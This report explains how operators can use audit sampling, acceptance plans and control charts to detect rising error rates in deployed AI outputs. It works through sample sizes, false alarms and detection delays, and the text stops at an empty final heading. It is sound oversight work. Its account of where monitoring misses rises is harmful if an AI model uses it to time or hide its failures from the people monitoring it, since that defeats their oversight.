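# Audit sampling for detecting rising error rates in deployed AI outputs: how much monitoring is enough to trigger a response

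## The stream, the sample and the three quantities that trade off

Audit sampling is the practice of judging a large collection of items by checking a small part of it. Accountants apply it to invoices and manufacturers to finished parts. Organisations that run AI systems need it too, because a busy system produces far more answers than people can read, and someone has to judge from a sample whether the error rate has risen. How much checking that takes is unsettled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which collected practitioners' views at workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" among its open questions.

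The output stream is the sequence of answers, decisions or actions that a deployed AI system produces. An error is an output that fails the operator's standard, such as a wrong refund amount or an invented citation. The operator has to keep that standard fixed during monitoring, because a stricter one raises the error rate even if the system hasn't changed. A label marks one output as an error or not an error, and usually comes from a human reviewer. The label rate is the share of outputs that are labeled.

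### Why somebody has to read the outputs

Ordinary software monitoring catches few of these errors. It checks whether servers respond, how fast, and with which status code, and a wrong answer can arrive on time with the code for success. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call such failures silent, unlike loud ones such as crashes and rejected requests, which set off alerts within minutes. They ran into a silent failure while stress-testing a gateway, the software that passes requests from applications to several AI providers. Two processes serving the same conversation overwrote each other's record of it, so the model answered without having seen some of the earlier turns. Every request returned the success code. Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because they were also scoring the consistency of the model's answers over a conversation, and those scores fell. The "error rate"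 on an operations dashboard would not have changed, because it counts failed requests. In this report, the term always means the share of outputs that are wrong.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests. In one case, a web server's error page got into the model's input, and the model reported it to the user as news of a crisis at an AI company. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. Wu's figures show how these failures were found, but not what fraction of all failures are silent, because he included only incidents with a silent phase. They also come from one person's assistant, which is a narrow base.

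Getting labels is the hard part of monitoring. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks whether the service keeps running, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. For functionality monitoring, their participants complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare against. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. They write about models that predict diagnoses and risks, and leave out text-generating models because, they argue, even the simpler case is unsolved. They also cite a review finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

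### What 200 labels a day can show

Suppose a system produces 50,000 outputs a day and, when working normally, gets 2% of them wrong. This baseline error rate amounts to 1,000 wrong outputs a day. A rise to 4% would add another 1,000 and do real harm. Reviewers can label 200 outputs a day, a label rate of 0.4%. The tolerable error rate, the highest the operator will accept, lies somewhere between 2% and 4%. The operator has to choose it, because no statistical method supplies it. In the test by Dolin and colleagues, the user sets it as a margin, and a model counts as degraded only when its performance has dropped by more than that margin.

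The reviewers should draw their 200 outputs at random, so that every output is equally likely to be chosen. On average, the share of errors in the sample then equals the share in the stream. If the reviewers read only the outputs that customers complained about, they would find more errors per hour but could not compare their count with the 2% baseline.

The number of errors in a sample varies around its average. If each of n labels has probability p of revealing an error, independently of the others, the number of errors follows the binomial distribution, with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1−p)). At a 2% error rate, a day's 200 labels contain 4 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 1.98. At 4% they contain 8, with a standard deviation of 2.77. When p is small, the Poisson distribution with the same mean gives nearly the same probabilities and is easier to use, because its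 standard deviation is the square root of the mean. For the chance of seven or more errors on a normal day, when the rate is 2%, the binomial gives 10.9% and the Poisson 11.1%.

Suppose the reviewers find seven errors today. At the baseline error rate, about one day in nine has seven or more errors. If the rate has risen to 4%, 45% of days have seven or fewer. Seven errors is unremarkable at either rate, so the reviewers can't tell from today's count alone whether the rate has risen.

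The size of the stream has only one small effect on the sample's precision. Because the reviewers never draw the same output twice from the 50,000, the sample is about 0.2% less noisy than the binomial formula implies. Two hundred random labels from a stream of five million would estimate its error rate just as well. Precision depends on the number of labels, so an operator who knows only the label rate cannot tell how precise the sample is. Halving the noise relative to the count takes four times as many labels.

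There is a more exact way to put how little one label is worth. Divide the probability of an observation at 4% by its probability at 2%, and the result, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the observation favours a rise. For the day with seven errors it is about 2.4. The logarithm of the ratio lets each label contribute separately. An error adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.69, and a correct output takes away 0.021, so it takes about 34 correct outputs to cancel one error. (The unit, when the logarithm is the natural one, is the nat.) The average contribution of a label when the true rate is 4% is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates:

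0.04 × ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079 nats per label.

Before the rise the average is negative, about −0.0063 nats per label here, and Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, identify this change of sign as the property that detection methods exploit. After the rise, a full day of 200 labels adds about 1.6 nats, enough to multiply the odds in favour of a rise by roughly five on a typical day. Smaller rises are much harder to detect, because a rise from 2% to 3% yields only 0.0022 nats per label, compared with 0.053 for a rise from 2% to 8%. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates about 3.5 nats per word fragment in its own setting, where a detector follows 33 measurements at every fragment a model writes. That is more than 400 times what a human verdict contributes in the running example, where each verdict is an expensive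 yes-or-no answer about a rare event and carries little information.

### False alarms, delay and run length

An operator who doesn't want to debate the results every day has to set a threshold. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever the day's error count reaches a fixed number. The rule can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when the error rate has not risen to a harmful level. It can also be slow to raise an alarm when the rate has risen. The time from the rise to the alarm is the detection delay, measured in labels, outputs or days.

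The average run length is the average time until an alarm. It should be long before the error rate rises, when every alarm is false, and short afterward, when it is the detection delay. If each check has the same chance α of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the average run length before a rise is 1/α checks. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that without independence, it is only guaranteed to be at least 1/(2α) + 1/2 checks, about half as long.

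The binomial distribution gives the figures below for the running example if the rate jumps from 2% to 4% at the start of a day and stays there. That day counts as the first day of the delay.

| Labels a day | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm per day | Average run length at 2% | Average delay at 4% | Extra wrong answers before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7 errors | 10.9% | 9 days | 1.4 days | 1,400 |
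| 200 | 9 errors | 2.0% | 50 days | 2.5 days | 2,500 |
| 200 | 11 errors | 0.25% | 395 days | 5.6 days | 5,600 |
| 400 | 16 errors | 0.76% | 131 days | 1.9 days | 1,900 |

With 200 labels, the operator can reduce false alarms only by accepting a longer delay. At a threshold of seven, the team investigates a healthy system every week or two and will probably stop taking the alarms seriously. At eleven, it gets about one false alarm a year, but the delay is four times as long. Doubling the labels can reduce both false alarms and delay. A threshold of 16 with 400 labels gives longer runs between false alarms and a shorter delay than a threshold of nine with 200. Raising the threshold to 18 with 400 labels would give about 710 days between false alarms and a delay of 3 days, compared with 395 days and 5.6 days for a threshold of eleven with 200.

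A run length of 50 days is an average over waits that vary widely, and the chance of a false alarm within the first ten days is still 18%.

The same trade-off appears when people run monitors on data. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a system for auditing clinical risk models, tested three thresholds for a monitor that accumulates evidence over time, with 48 simulated runs at each. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest cut false alarms from 59 to 11 but raised the average detection lag from 1.46 to 2.87 time windows. That average excludes the runs in which the monitor never detected the change, which rose from 7 to 10 of the 48, so it somewhat understates how much detection worsened at the highest threshold.

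Run lengths and delays are counted in observations, so how long they last depends on how often observations are made. Xie and colleagues give an example in which a method needs 60 observations to detect a small shift. They note that this takes two months at one observation a day and one second at 60 a second. (With a lower threshold, the method would have detected the shift sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112, long before the shift at 500.) *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a factory chart with a 0.27% chance of a false alarm per check, which gives a run length of about 370 checks. The factory makes 30 checks an hour, so it would get a false alarm about every 12 hours of production. An AI operator who checked once a day under the same rule would get one about once a year.

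### The shape of the rise

The table above assumes that the error rate rises suddenly, from one day to the next, and stays at the new level. Software changes can cause such a rise. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists regressions caused by updates among the standing problems of running language models in production. Classical detection theory also starts from a sudden, lasting change, which is the easiest kind to reason about.

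Rises can also be gradual. A machine-learning textbook from Packt describes incremental change as a small shift followed by progressively bigger ones. If the error rate in the running example climbs by 0.1 percentage points a day, it takes 20 days to get from 2% to 4%. After five days, the reviewers should expect five errors a day instead of four, a difference of half a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in a single count. By the twentieth day, the system has produced about 10,500 more wrong answers than it would have at the baseline. According to NCSS's *P Charts*, a manual for statistical software, a chart of daily proportions is poor at detecting drifts and small shifts because it gives no signal until one point crosses the limit.

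A temporary rise may end before anyone notices it. If the error rate doubles for two days and then falls back, the system gives 2,000 extra wrong answers. A daily threshold of nine misses the episode 35% of the time, and a threshold of eleven misses it 67% of the time. Shorter episodes barely show up in the sample, since six hours at the doubled rate adds 250 extra errors to the stream but, on average, only one to the sample. A slower, stricter rule that works well against a lasting rise can be useless against a temporary one, because the extra errors may stop before the rule has enough evidence to trigger. Some temporary rises recur, for instance when a certain kind of request comes in every weekend, which gives the operator another chance to detect them.

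What counts as enough labeling depends on what an operator wants from it, and each of the six answers that follow starts from a different aim. For an auditor, a sample is enough when it puts an upper bound on the error rate. In manufacturing quality control, it is enough when it can distinguish a day that calls for investigation from ordinary noise. Sequential statistical methods are designed to minimize the detection delay for a given frequency of false alarms, and a more recent group of these methods gives priority to guaranteeing few false alarms, even when the baseline is unknown. With machine graders, which are AI models that judge the outputs of other models, an operator can cover every output and have people check the graders. In the adaptive approach, the operator assumes that labels will stay scarce and uses easily obtained signals to choose the outputs where labels would be most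 informative.

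## The auditor's answer: a fixed sample that bounds the error rate

Auditors who check a company's records have a problem much like the AI operator's. Suppose the company requires a manager to approve every large payment. The auditor wants to know how often staff skipped the approval during the year, but has time to check only some of the payments. Each payment either has the approval or lacks it, so the auditor can give it a yes-or-no label, as reviewers do with AI outputs. Auditors call this kind of sampling attribute sampling.

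*AS 2315*, the sampling standard of PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees auditors of listed companies, says sample size should depend on three factors: the tolerable rate of deviations, the expected rate, and the acceptable risk of trusting a control that doesn't work. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard, uses the same factors. Auditors need a larger sample when the tolerable rate is lower, the expected rate is higher, or they want more assurance. They may also choose the size by judgment, but PCAOB expects the sample to be at least about as large as an efficient statistical sample.

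An operator can use this method but should be wary of adopting auditors' tolerable error rates. PCAOB suggests a rate of 5% or less when the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when other tests add to it. HUD (2011), the US housing department, gives its auditors a range of 5–10%. Rates this high are reasonable for missing approvals because, as PCAOB points out, a payment without a recorded approval may still have been properly authorized, whereas a wrong answer from an AI system is an actual error.

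### Samples without a single error

In the simplest case, called discovery sampling, the auditor expects to find no errors at all. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that n random outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants n to be large enough that a clean sample would be unlikely, with a probability of 5%, if the error rate were as high as p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

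For p = 5% this gives 58.4, so 59 clean outputs rule out an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence. A stream with that error rate would produce such a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Ruling out 2% takes 149 clean outputs, and ruling out 1% takes 299. In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% finds no deviations in 60 items and may accept the result. Two deviations would be too many, even though the sample rate would be only 3.3%, because the true rate could easily be above 5%.

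The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the sample size is about 3/p. A clean sample of n outputs therefore puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, a shortcut called the rule of three. A day with 200 clean labels would give a limit of about 1.5%.

When the sample does contain errors, auditors look up the limit in a table. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces one from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' guide. For error-free samples of 100, 150 and 300 items, the limits are 3.0%, 2.0% and 1.0%, matching the rule of three. One error in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%.

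These limits hold even if errors come in clusters, provided reviewers draw the sample at random, because the calculation depends on that draw and not on how the system makes its mistakes. IAASA warns against block selection, in which the auditor takes a run of consecutive items, because neighboring items tend to be alike. Labeling the first 200 outputs of the morning would be block selection. Under both standards, auditors also count an item as a deviation if they cannot check it, for instance because paperwork is lost. An operator could apply the same rule to outputs whose logs are missing.

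Discovery sampling doesn't work in the running example because the system gets 2% of its outputs wrong even when nothing has changed. Ruling out a 4% error rate takes 74 labels with no errors, and a healthy system would produce that result only 22% of the time. The auditor therefore needs a larger sample that allows for some errors. A typical healthy day has four errors in 200 labels, which gives an upper limit of 4.6% in the table, too high to rule out a doubling. Two typical days have eight errors in 400 labels, which lowers the limit to 3.6%.

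Clean samples are more useful for errors that should never happen, such as revealing one customer's data to another. But a clean day of 200 labels is still compatible with a leak rate as high as 1.5%, or 750 leaks a day. After 30 clean days, the upper limit falls to 0.05%, or 25 leaks a day.

### Healthy periods that fail and bad periods that pass

Manufacturers developed a similar method, acceptance sampling, for deciding whether to accept a batch of parts, called a lot. A sampling plan consists of a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the largest number of defective parts the sample can contain for the lot to pass. An AI operator can treat the outputs from one period as a lot and raise an alarm if the lot fails.

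The operating characteristic curve shows how well a plan separates good lots from bad ones. For every error rate, it gives the probability that the lot passes, which is the binomial probability of finding c errors or fewer. The table below gives points on this curve for two plans in the running example. The first is the clean sample of 74, and the second uses three days of labels.

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 74 labels, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 600 labels, up to 18 errors allowed |
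|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 22% | 96% |
| 3% | 10% | 56% |
| 4% | 5% | 12% |
| 5% | 2% | 1% |

The chance of failing a good lot is called the producer's risk, because the producer bears the cost of rejection. The chance of passing a bad lot is the consumer's risk. If a 2% error rate is good and 4% is bad, the plan with 74 labels has a producer's risk of 78% and a consumer's risk of 5%. With 600 labels, the producer's risk is 4% and the consumer's risk is 12%. Neither plan gives a clear result for a rate of 3%, and an operator who considers 3% harmful would need a larger sample than either.

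Allowing no errors in a sample requires the fewest labels, but it can increase the total amount of checking because more normal batches fail. Dodge and Romig (1941) showed this in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, using lots of 1,000 parts from a process that normally made 0.45% of them defective. They required that a lot with 3% defective parts pass no more than 10% of the time. Inspectors could meet this requirement with 75 parts and no defects allowed, with 170 parts and two allowed, or with 325 parts and six allowed. Whenever a sample failed, they had to check every remaining part in the lot. With 75 parts, 28.7% of normal lots failed, so the inspectors checked 340 parts per lot on average. With 170 parts, only 4.2% of normal lots failed and the average was 205, the lowest of any combination.

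An AI operator can't copy this arrangement in full. Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors could check a whole lot whenever its sample failed, and replace the bad parts before anyone used them. Reviewers who label 200 outputs a day can't read the other 49,800, and users have already received the answers. Acting on a failed sample can protect future users, but does little for people who used the system in the past three days. Dodge and Romig also assumed that inspectors never overlook a defect. If reviewers miss one error in five, a true error rate of 4% looks like 3.2%, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

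Published sampling plans are easy to misread because many are listed by the defect rate they usually accept. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) uses an acceptable quality level, the highest percentage of defects that the buyer considers satisfactory as a long-run average. It cautions that this figure alone does not describe the buyer's protection for a single lot. In *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection Under Military Standard 105D*, Brown and Rutemiller give an example with a level of 1.5% and lots of 400, where the plan samples 50 parts and allows two defects. By the binomial formula, that plan passes a lot with 4% defective parts 68% of the time, and a lot with 10% defective parts 11% of the time. An operator who took 1.5% as the tolerable error rate would greatly overestimate the protection the plan gives.

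### How many labels it takes to tell 4% from 2%

Instead of trying out plans one by one, an operator can calculate the sample size from the two error rates and the two risks. Let p₀ be the baseline error rate and p₁ the harmful one. The alarm limit has to be far enough above p₀ that a healthy system rarely crosses it, and far enough below p₁ that a degraded system usually does. Each distance is a multiple of the standard deviation of the sample's error rate, which shrinks with the square root of n. Setting the sum of the two distances equal to p₁ − p₀ and solving for n gives

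n = [ ( z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

The multipliers come from the normal distribution, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* also uses to approximate the binomial when deriving a similar formula. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.645. For a 90% chance of an alarm when the rate really is 4% (90% power), z₂ is 1.282. The numerator is 1.645 × 0.140 + 1.282 × 0.196 = 0.481. Dividing by 0.02 and squaring gives about 580 labels, or three days of the reviewers' work.

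The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher figure, about 615 labels, because error counts are whole numbers and their distribution is lopsided. The difference is small for planning purposes. With 600 labels, setting the alarm at 19 errors gives a 3.6% chance of a false alarm and an 88% chance of detecting a 4% error rate. Setting it at 18 errors raises those chances to 6.1% and 92%.

The size of the rise matters much more. Telling 3% from 2% with the same two risks takes about 2,000 labels, or ten days. Halving the difference between the rates would quadruple the sample if the noise stayed the same, but the noise is slightly lower at 3%, so the sample grows a little less than fourfold.

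The formula also assumes that the baseline error rate is known, but someone has to measure it first. Estimating a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 labels. Collecting them takes fifteen days of reviewing, during which the error rate has to stay stable. The auditor's upper limit needs no baseline because it depends only on the sample.

### Why "review 1% of outputs" is a poor rule

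The formula leaves out the size of the stream, which hardly affects a sample's precision. About 580 labels are therefore enough for 50,000 outputs or 5 million. IAASA also calls the effect of population size negligible, except when the population is small.

Sampling a fixed percentage gives less protection for small lots than for large ones, though many people expect a sample to be a percentage. According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, manufacturers used to inspect a fixed share of each lot, often 5%, 10% or 20%, in the mistaken belief that this gave constant protection. The textbook gives the example of a 10% sample with no defects allowed. If 4% of the parts are defective, a lot of 50 passes 81% of the time, a lot of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. A producer could therefore get more of these parts accepted by submitting them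 in small lots.

For AI outputs, a 1% rule gives equally uneven results, with too few labels for small systems and far more than needed for large ones. A system with 2,000 outputs a day would get 20 labels, and if its error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, reviewers would find no errors on 44% of days. A system with 5 million outputs a day would get 50,000 labels, more than 80 times as many as it takes to tell a 4% error rate from 2%.

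There are two better reasons to check more outputs in a larger stream. First, a large stream often serves groups whose error rates need to be judged separately. IAASA allows auditors to apply the results from one part of a population only to that part, so an operator who wants to detect a doubling in each of ten languages needs about 580 labels per language, or 5,800 in all. Second, a missed rise does more damage when the system produces more outputs. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objected to fixing the producer's and consumer's risks without regard to lot size, and the Department of Defense tables prescribe larger samples for larger lots. Hald's objection is a good argument for accepting less risk when more is at stake, but it doesn't justify checking a fixed percentage, since the benefit of each additional label falls as the sample grows.

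### Repeating the audit every three days

A fixed sample suits a decision that an operator makes once, such as whether to keep a new model version after its first three days. The operator gets a bound on the error rate at a stated confidence level, and can show it to a customer or regulator who knows nothing about the system's history. Monitoring is harder because the operator has to answer the same question repeatedly.

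An auditor who tests a healthy control once a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can expect one false alarm in 20 years. An AI operator who runs the same test every three days can expect about six a year. Auditing standards give false alarms less weight than missed faults. The PCAOB treats false alarms as a matter of efficiency, because the extra work that follows would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right conclusion. That reasoning is sound for an annual audit, but weaker for an operations team that has to investigate false alarms this often.

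The operator can fix this by choosing a stricter test. By the same formula, a test with one false alarm a year and the same 90% power needs about 815 labels per audit, which takes the reviewers about four days. This adds only one day between verdicts, so anyone who rejects audits as monitors because of their false alarms is overstating the problem.

Waiting for the sample to fill up is a bigger drawback, because a rise can begin partway through a period. With 600 labels and an alarm at 19 errors, a doubling that begins on the first day of the period triggers the alarm 88% of the time. If it begins on the third day, two days of healthy outputs dilute the sample, and the chance falls to about one in four. Averaged over the three possible starting days, the detection delay is 3.4 days, or about 3,400 extra wrong answers, and a healthy system gives a false alarm every 84 days. With the same reviewers,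 checking each day's 200 labels against a limit of ten errors gives a delay of 3.6 days and a false alarm every 134 days. Raising the three-day limit to 20 errors gives a delay of 3.8 days and a false alarm every 149 days. For a doubling, pooling three days of labels therefore has almost no advantage over judging each day separately, because the longer wait offsets the larger sample's greater precision.

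Each audit's verdict also depends only on its own sample. Suppose that two consecutive audits of 600 labels find 18 errors each. Both pass, so the operator does nothing, even though a healthy system would produce 36 or more errors in 1,200 labels only 1.2% of the time. Auditors do use earlier results to estimate the expected rate for the next sample, but this affects only the sample's size. Acceptance inspectors go further by using switching rules that tighten inspection when quality deteriorates. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current international standard for a continuing series of lots, relies on such rules. But even these rules carry over little more than whether recent lots passed or failed, so two audits that each fall one error short of an alarm count as two passes.

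## Shewhart's answer: compare each day's sample with control limits

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, invented the control chart in the 1920s to follow a production process over time, whereas auditors and acceptance inspectors judge a batch of finished work. The user takes a sample at regular intervals, plots a figure such as the share of defective parts, and investigates when a point falls outside limits drawn on the chart.

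In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) asks the reader to write the letter *a* several times. No two come out the same, because of rough paper, an uneven pencil and other small causes that nobody could list in full. Yet each person's letters vary within a characteristic range and look different from anyone else's. Shewhart called a process controlled when past experience lets us predict, within limits, how it will vary.

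Quality engineers now attribute such predictable variation to common causes, the many small influences that are always present. Special causes, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material, come from outside the usual pattern, and an investigator has a good chance of finding and removing them. In the running example, two errors one day and six the next is common-cause variation, while a software update that doubles the error rate is a special cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* applies the distinction to AI systems in hospitals and points out that both kinds of cause can lower a model's performance, so hospitals need a statistical procedure to tell them apart.

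A process can be in control and still make too many errors. If a system had always got 6% of its outputs wrong, a chart centered on 6% would show nothing unusual, and the operator could reduce the errors only by changing the system. Control limits therefore can't replace a tolerable error rate.

### The dispute over three standard deviations

Shewhart usually drew his limits three standard deviations from the average, and said the justification for them was that they worked. He presented them as an economic rule for showing when quality is "varying more than is economically desirable". The user can make two mistakes. One is to look for a special cause when there is none, which wastes effort and can do harm, because repeatedly adjusting a stable process makes it more variable. An operator who rewrites an AI system's instructions after every day with seven errors is making this mistake. The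 other is to dismiss a real change as noise. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who did most to spread Shewhart's methods, held that three-standard-deviation limits keep the combined loss from both mistakes low under a wide range of conditions. He denied that a control chart is a hypothesis test, since nobody can specify in advance the population from which a factory's future output will come.

Many statisticians reply that every chart has some rate of false alarms and some detection delay, whatever its users call it, and that users should judge it by its run lengths. In a 2000 review of the field's controversies, Woodall described the disputes as frequent and often very intense. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, partly agree with each side. When a team first studies past data, the process is often unstable, so probability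 calculations that assume stability mean little. Run lengths become useful once the team has a stable baseline and is watching for departures from it.

They also argue against a common defense of the three-standard-deviation rule, that most points from a stable process fall inside the limits whatever the distribution of the data. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that no more than one point in nine falls outside, so a daily chart could still give a false alarm every nine days on average. The defense also leaves out how quickly the chart detects a change.

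Shewhart's economic aim supports the statisticians. To keep losses low, an operator has to know how often each kind of mistake will happen and how much loss it causes, and run lengths show how often. The argument gives no special reason to set the limits at three standard deviations. At the factory in *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification*, standard charts would have stopped production far more often than the existing rules did, and the researchers judged this unacceptable.

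### Building a chart for the error rate

The standard chart for a proportion is the p-chart. Its center line is the baseline error rate, 2% in the running example. Each day's 200 labels form one point, called a subgroup, and the standard deviation of the daily error rate is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.99%.

The upper limit is 2% + 3 × 0.99% = 4.97%, or 9.94 errors, so ten errors raise an alarm. If the reviewers label only 150 outputs one day, that day's limit rises to 5.43%, and nine errors raise an alarm.

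The lower limit would be −0.97%, so in practice there isn't one. Even a day without errors does not signal a change, since a healthy system has such a day about every 57 days. This gap matters because a fall in the error count may mean that the reviewers have stopped noticing errors. With a 2% baseline, the lower limit is above zero only if each point contains more than 441 labels.

The operator also has to decide which labels to group together. The principle of rational subgrouping is to choose subgroups so that a special cause shows up as a difference between them rather than as variation within them. If an update goes live at noon, for example, the operator should start a new subgroup then, because a full day's sample would mix the two versions. Grouping by time alone also hides a problem that affects only some requests. If the error rate doubles from 2% to 4% in one of ten languages with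 equal traffic, the overall rate rises only to 2.2%.

If the operator charts each of the ten languages separately, with 20 labels a day for each, the three-standard-deviation rule raises an alarm at three errors, and a chart takes 23 days on average to detect a doubling of that language's error rate. Each chart gives a false alarm about every 141 days, so the operator gets one from the ten charts about every 15 days. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend considering the overall false-alarm rate when setting limits for many charts at once.

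### More false alarms than the normal curve promises

Under a normal distribution, 0.135% of points land more than three standard deviations above the average, which would mean one false alarm in 741 days. The exact binomial probability of ten or more errors in 200 labels is 0.75%, or one false alarm in 134 days.

At low error rates, high error counts are more common than the symmetric normal curve predicts. A count that averages four, for example, can fall at most four below its average but can rise much further above it. Larger samples reduce this discrepancy only slowly. Even with 1,000 labels per point, false alarms are nearly twice as frequent as predicted.

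Whole numbers cause a second difficulty, since no limit gives a run length close to 741 days. The binomial distribution gives these figures for the available choices:

| Alarm at | Average run length at 2% | Average delay at 4% | Average delay at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors (three standard deviations) | 134 days | 3.6 days | 12 days |
| 11 errors | 395 days | 5.6 days | 25 days |
| 12 errors | 1,270 days | 9.3 days | 54 days |

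Choosing the limit from a table like this is better than setting it at three standard deviations. Zwetsloot and colleagues likewise advise basing limits on the actual distribution of the plotted figure when it is far from normal. An operator can automate the choice with p-values. The p-value of a day's count is the probability that a healthy system would produce at least that many errors, which is 0.75% for ten errors and 0.25% for eleven. To average at most one false alarm a year, the operator should set the alarm to go off when the p-value is at most 1/365 (0.27%). That puts the limit at eleven errors, and the limit adjusts automatically when the number of labels changes. *Statistical process control via p-values* proves that the average run length is then at least 365 days, provided that each day's p-value stays valid whatever happened on earlier days.

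### Charting the outputs between errors

Quality engineers often chart the gaps between rare events. In the running example, the number of labels from one error to the next averages 50 at the baseline and 25 after the error rate doubles. Reviewers add a point to the chart whenever they find an error, without waiting for the end of the day. The chart can also reveal a fall in the error rate, which the p-chart cannot. At the baseline, a gap of more than 327 labels has a probability of 0.135%, so a gap that long suggests that the system has improved or the reviewers have become careless.

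Single gaps between errors are much worse at revealing a rise. The shortest possible gap is one label, and even in a healthy system one error in 50 comes directly after another. If the operator raised an alarm only at gaps of one label, the strictest possible rule for single gaps, a false alarm would still occur every 12.5 days on average.

Counting the labels needed to find several errors works better. Suppose the reviewers count labels until the tenth error, raise an alarm if the total is 200 or fewer, and then start again. A healthy system gives a false alarm about every 334 days. If the error rate doubles just as a new count begins, the average delay is 4.5 days, and somewhat longer if it doubles partway through a count. The daily limit of eleven errors has a delay of 5.6 days with slightly fewer false alarms, so this method is a modest improvement.

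Some practitioners transform the gaps to make them approximately normally distributed before charting. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite research showing that a widely recommended transformation makes it exceptionally hard to detect when the gaps are getting shorter, which is the change an operator most wants to detect. Gap charts also need a long baseline. In simulations for *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025), the average run length came close to its intended value only when the baseline contained more than 5,000 events.

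### Rules for suspicious patterns

Like a repeated audit, a p-chart with a single limit uses only the current day's sample, so a week with eight or nine errors each day raises no alarm. In 1956 the Western Electric Company published a handbook with extra rules, now called run rules, that also detect patterns inside the limits. Under one of them, two out of three consecutive points count as a signal if both are more than two standard deviations from the center line, on the same side. In the running example, this rule raises an alarm when two days out of three have eight or more errors.

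Adding this rule to the ten-error limit shortens the detection delay from 3.6 days to 2.8 when the error rate doubles, and from 12 days to 8 when it rises to 3%. It also makes false alarms more frequent, with one every 94 days instead of every 134. If the operator raises the single-day limit to eleven errors to compensate, false alarms come every 155 days and the delays are 3.2 and 10 days, all better than with the ten-error limit alone. The operator can therefore keep run rules and deal with the extra false alarms by recalculating the limits.

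Another popular rule, which looks for nine consecutive points on the same side of the center line, isn't worth adding. After the error rate doubles, it takes 15 days on average to see nine straight days with more than four errors, and by then the single-day limit has nearly always raised an alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues also warn against certain run-rule charts that perform well in studies only because the change comes at the very start of monitoring.

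Run rules are a makeshift way to give a chart memory. Charts designed to accumulate evidence, such as the CUSUM, detect small and moderate rises faster. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compared four methods on simulated rates of unnecessary bone scans between 5.9% and 11.4%, and the p-chart was the slowest to signal a change. The p-chart is still useful for large or temporary rises, so Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running a Shewhart chart alongside one with memory. If the error rate in the running example jumped to 8%, the ten-error limit would have a 96% chance of raising an alarm on the first day.

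### Setting up and maintaining a chart

Zwetsloot and colleagues consider the preparation for a control chart more important than the monitoring itself, although most research concerns the monitoring. They divide the work into four phases. First the team decides what to measure, how to sample it and whether the measurements are reliable. For an AI operator, this includes checking that two reviewers agree on what an error is. The team then studies an initial set of data for outliers and patterns, removes periods with a known special cause, and estimates the baseline from the rest. Live monitoring begins only after these steps, with a written plan for what to do after an alarm.

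They advise against copying the average run lengths of 200 or 370 points that researchers favor. The operator should choose a run length by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed ones, and should also decide which changes are large enough to matter. If a rise from 2% to 2.5% would do no real harm, the operator can widen the limits so that such a rise rarely triggers an alarm.

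In the fourth phase, maintenance, the team checks whether the baseline still fits. If the error rate has crept up unnoticed, say to 3%, and the operator recalculates the center line from recent data, the three-standard-deviation limit rises from ten errors to fourteen and the deterioration becomes part of the baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that people who know the process have to decide which changes to fix and which to build into a new baseline, and that the field still lacks good guidelines for this.

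### Control charts on AI outputs in hospitals

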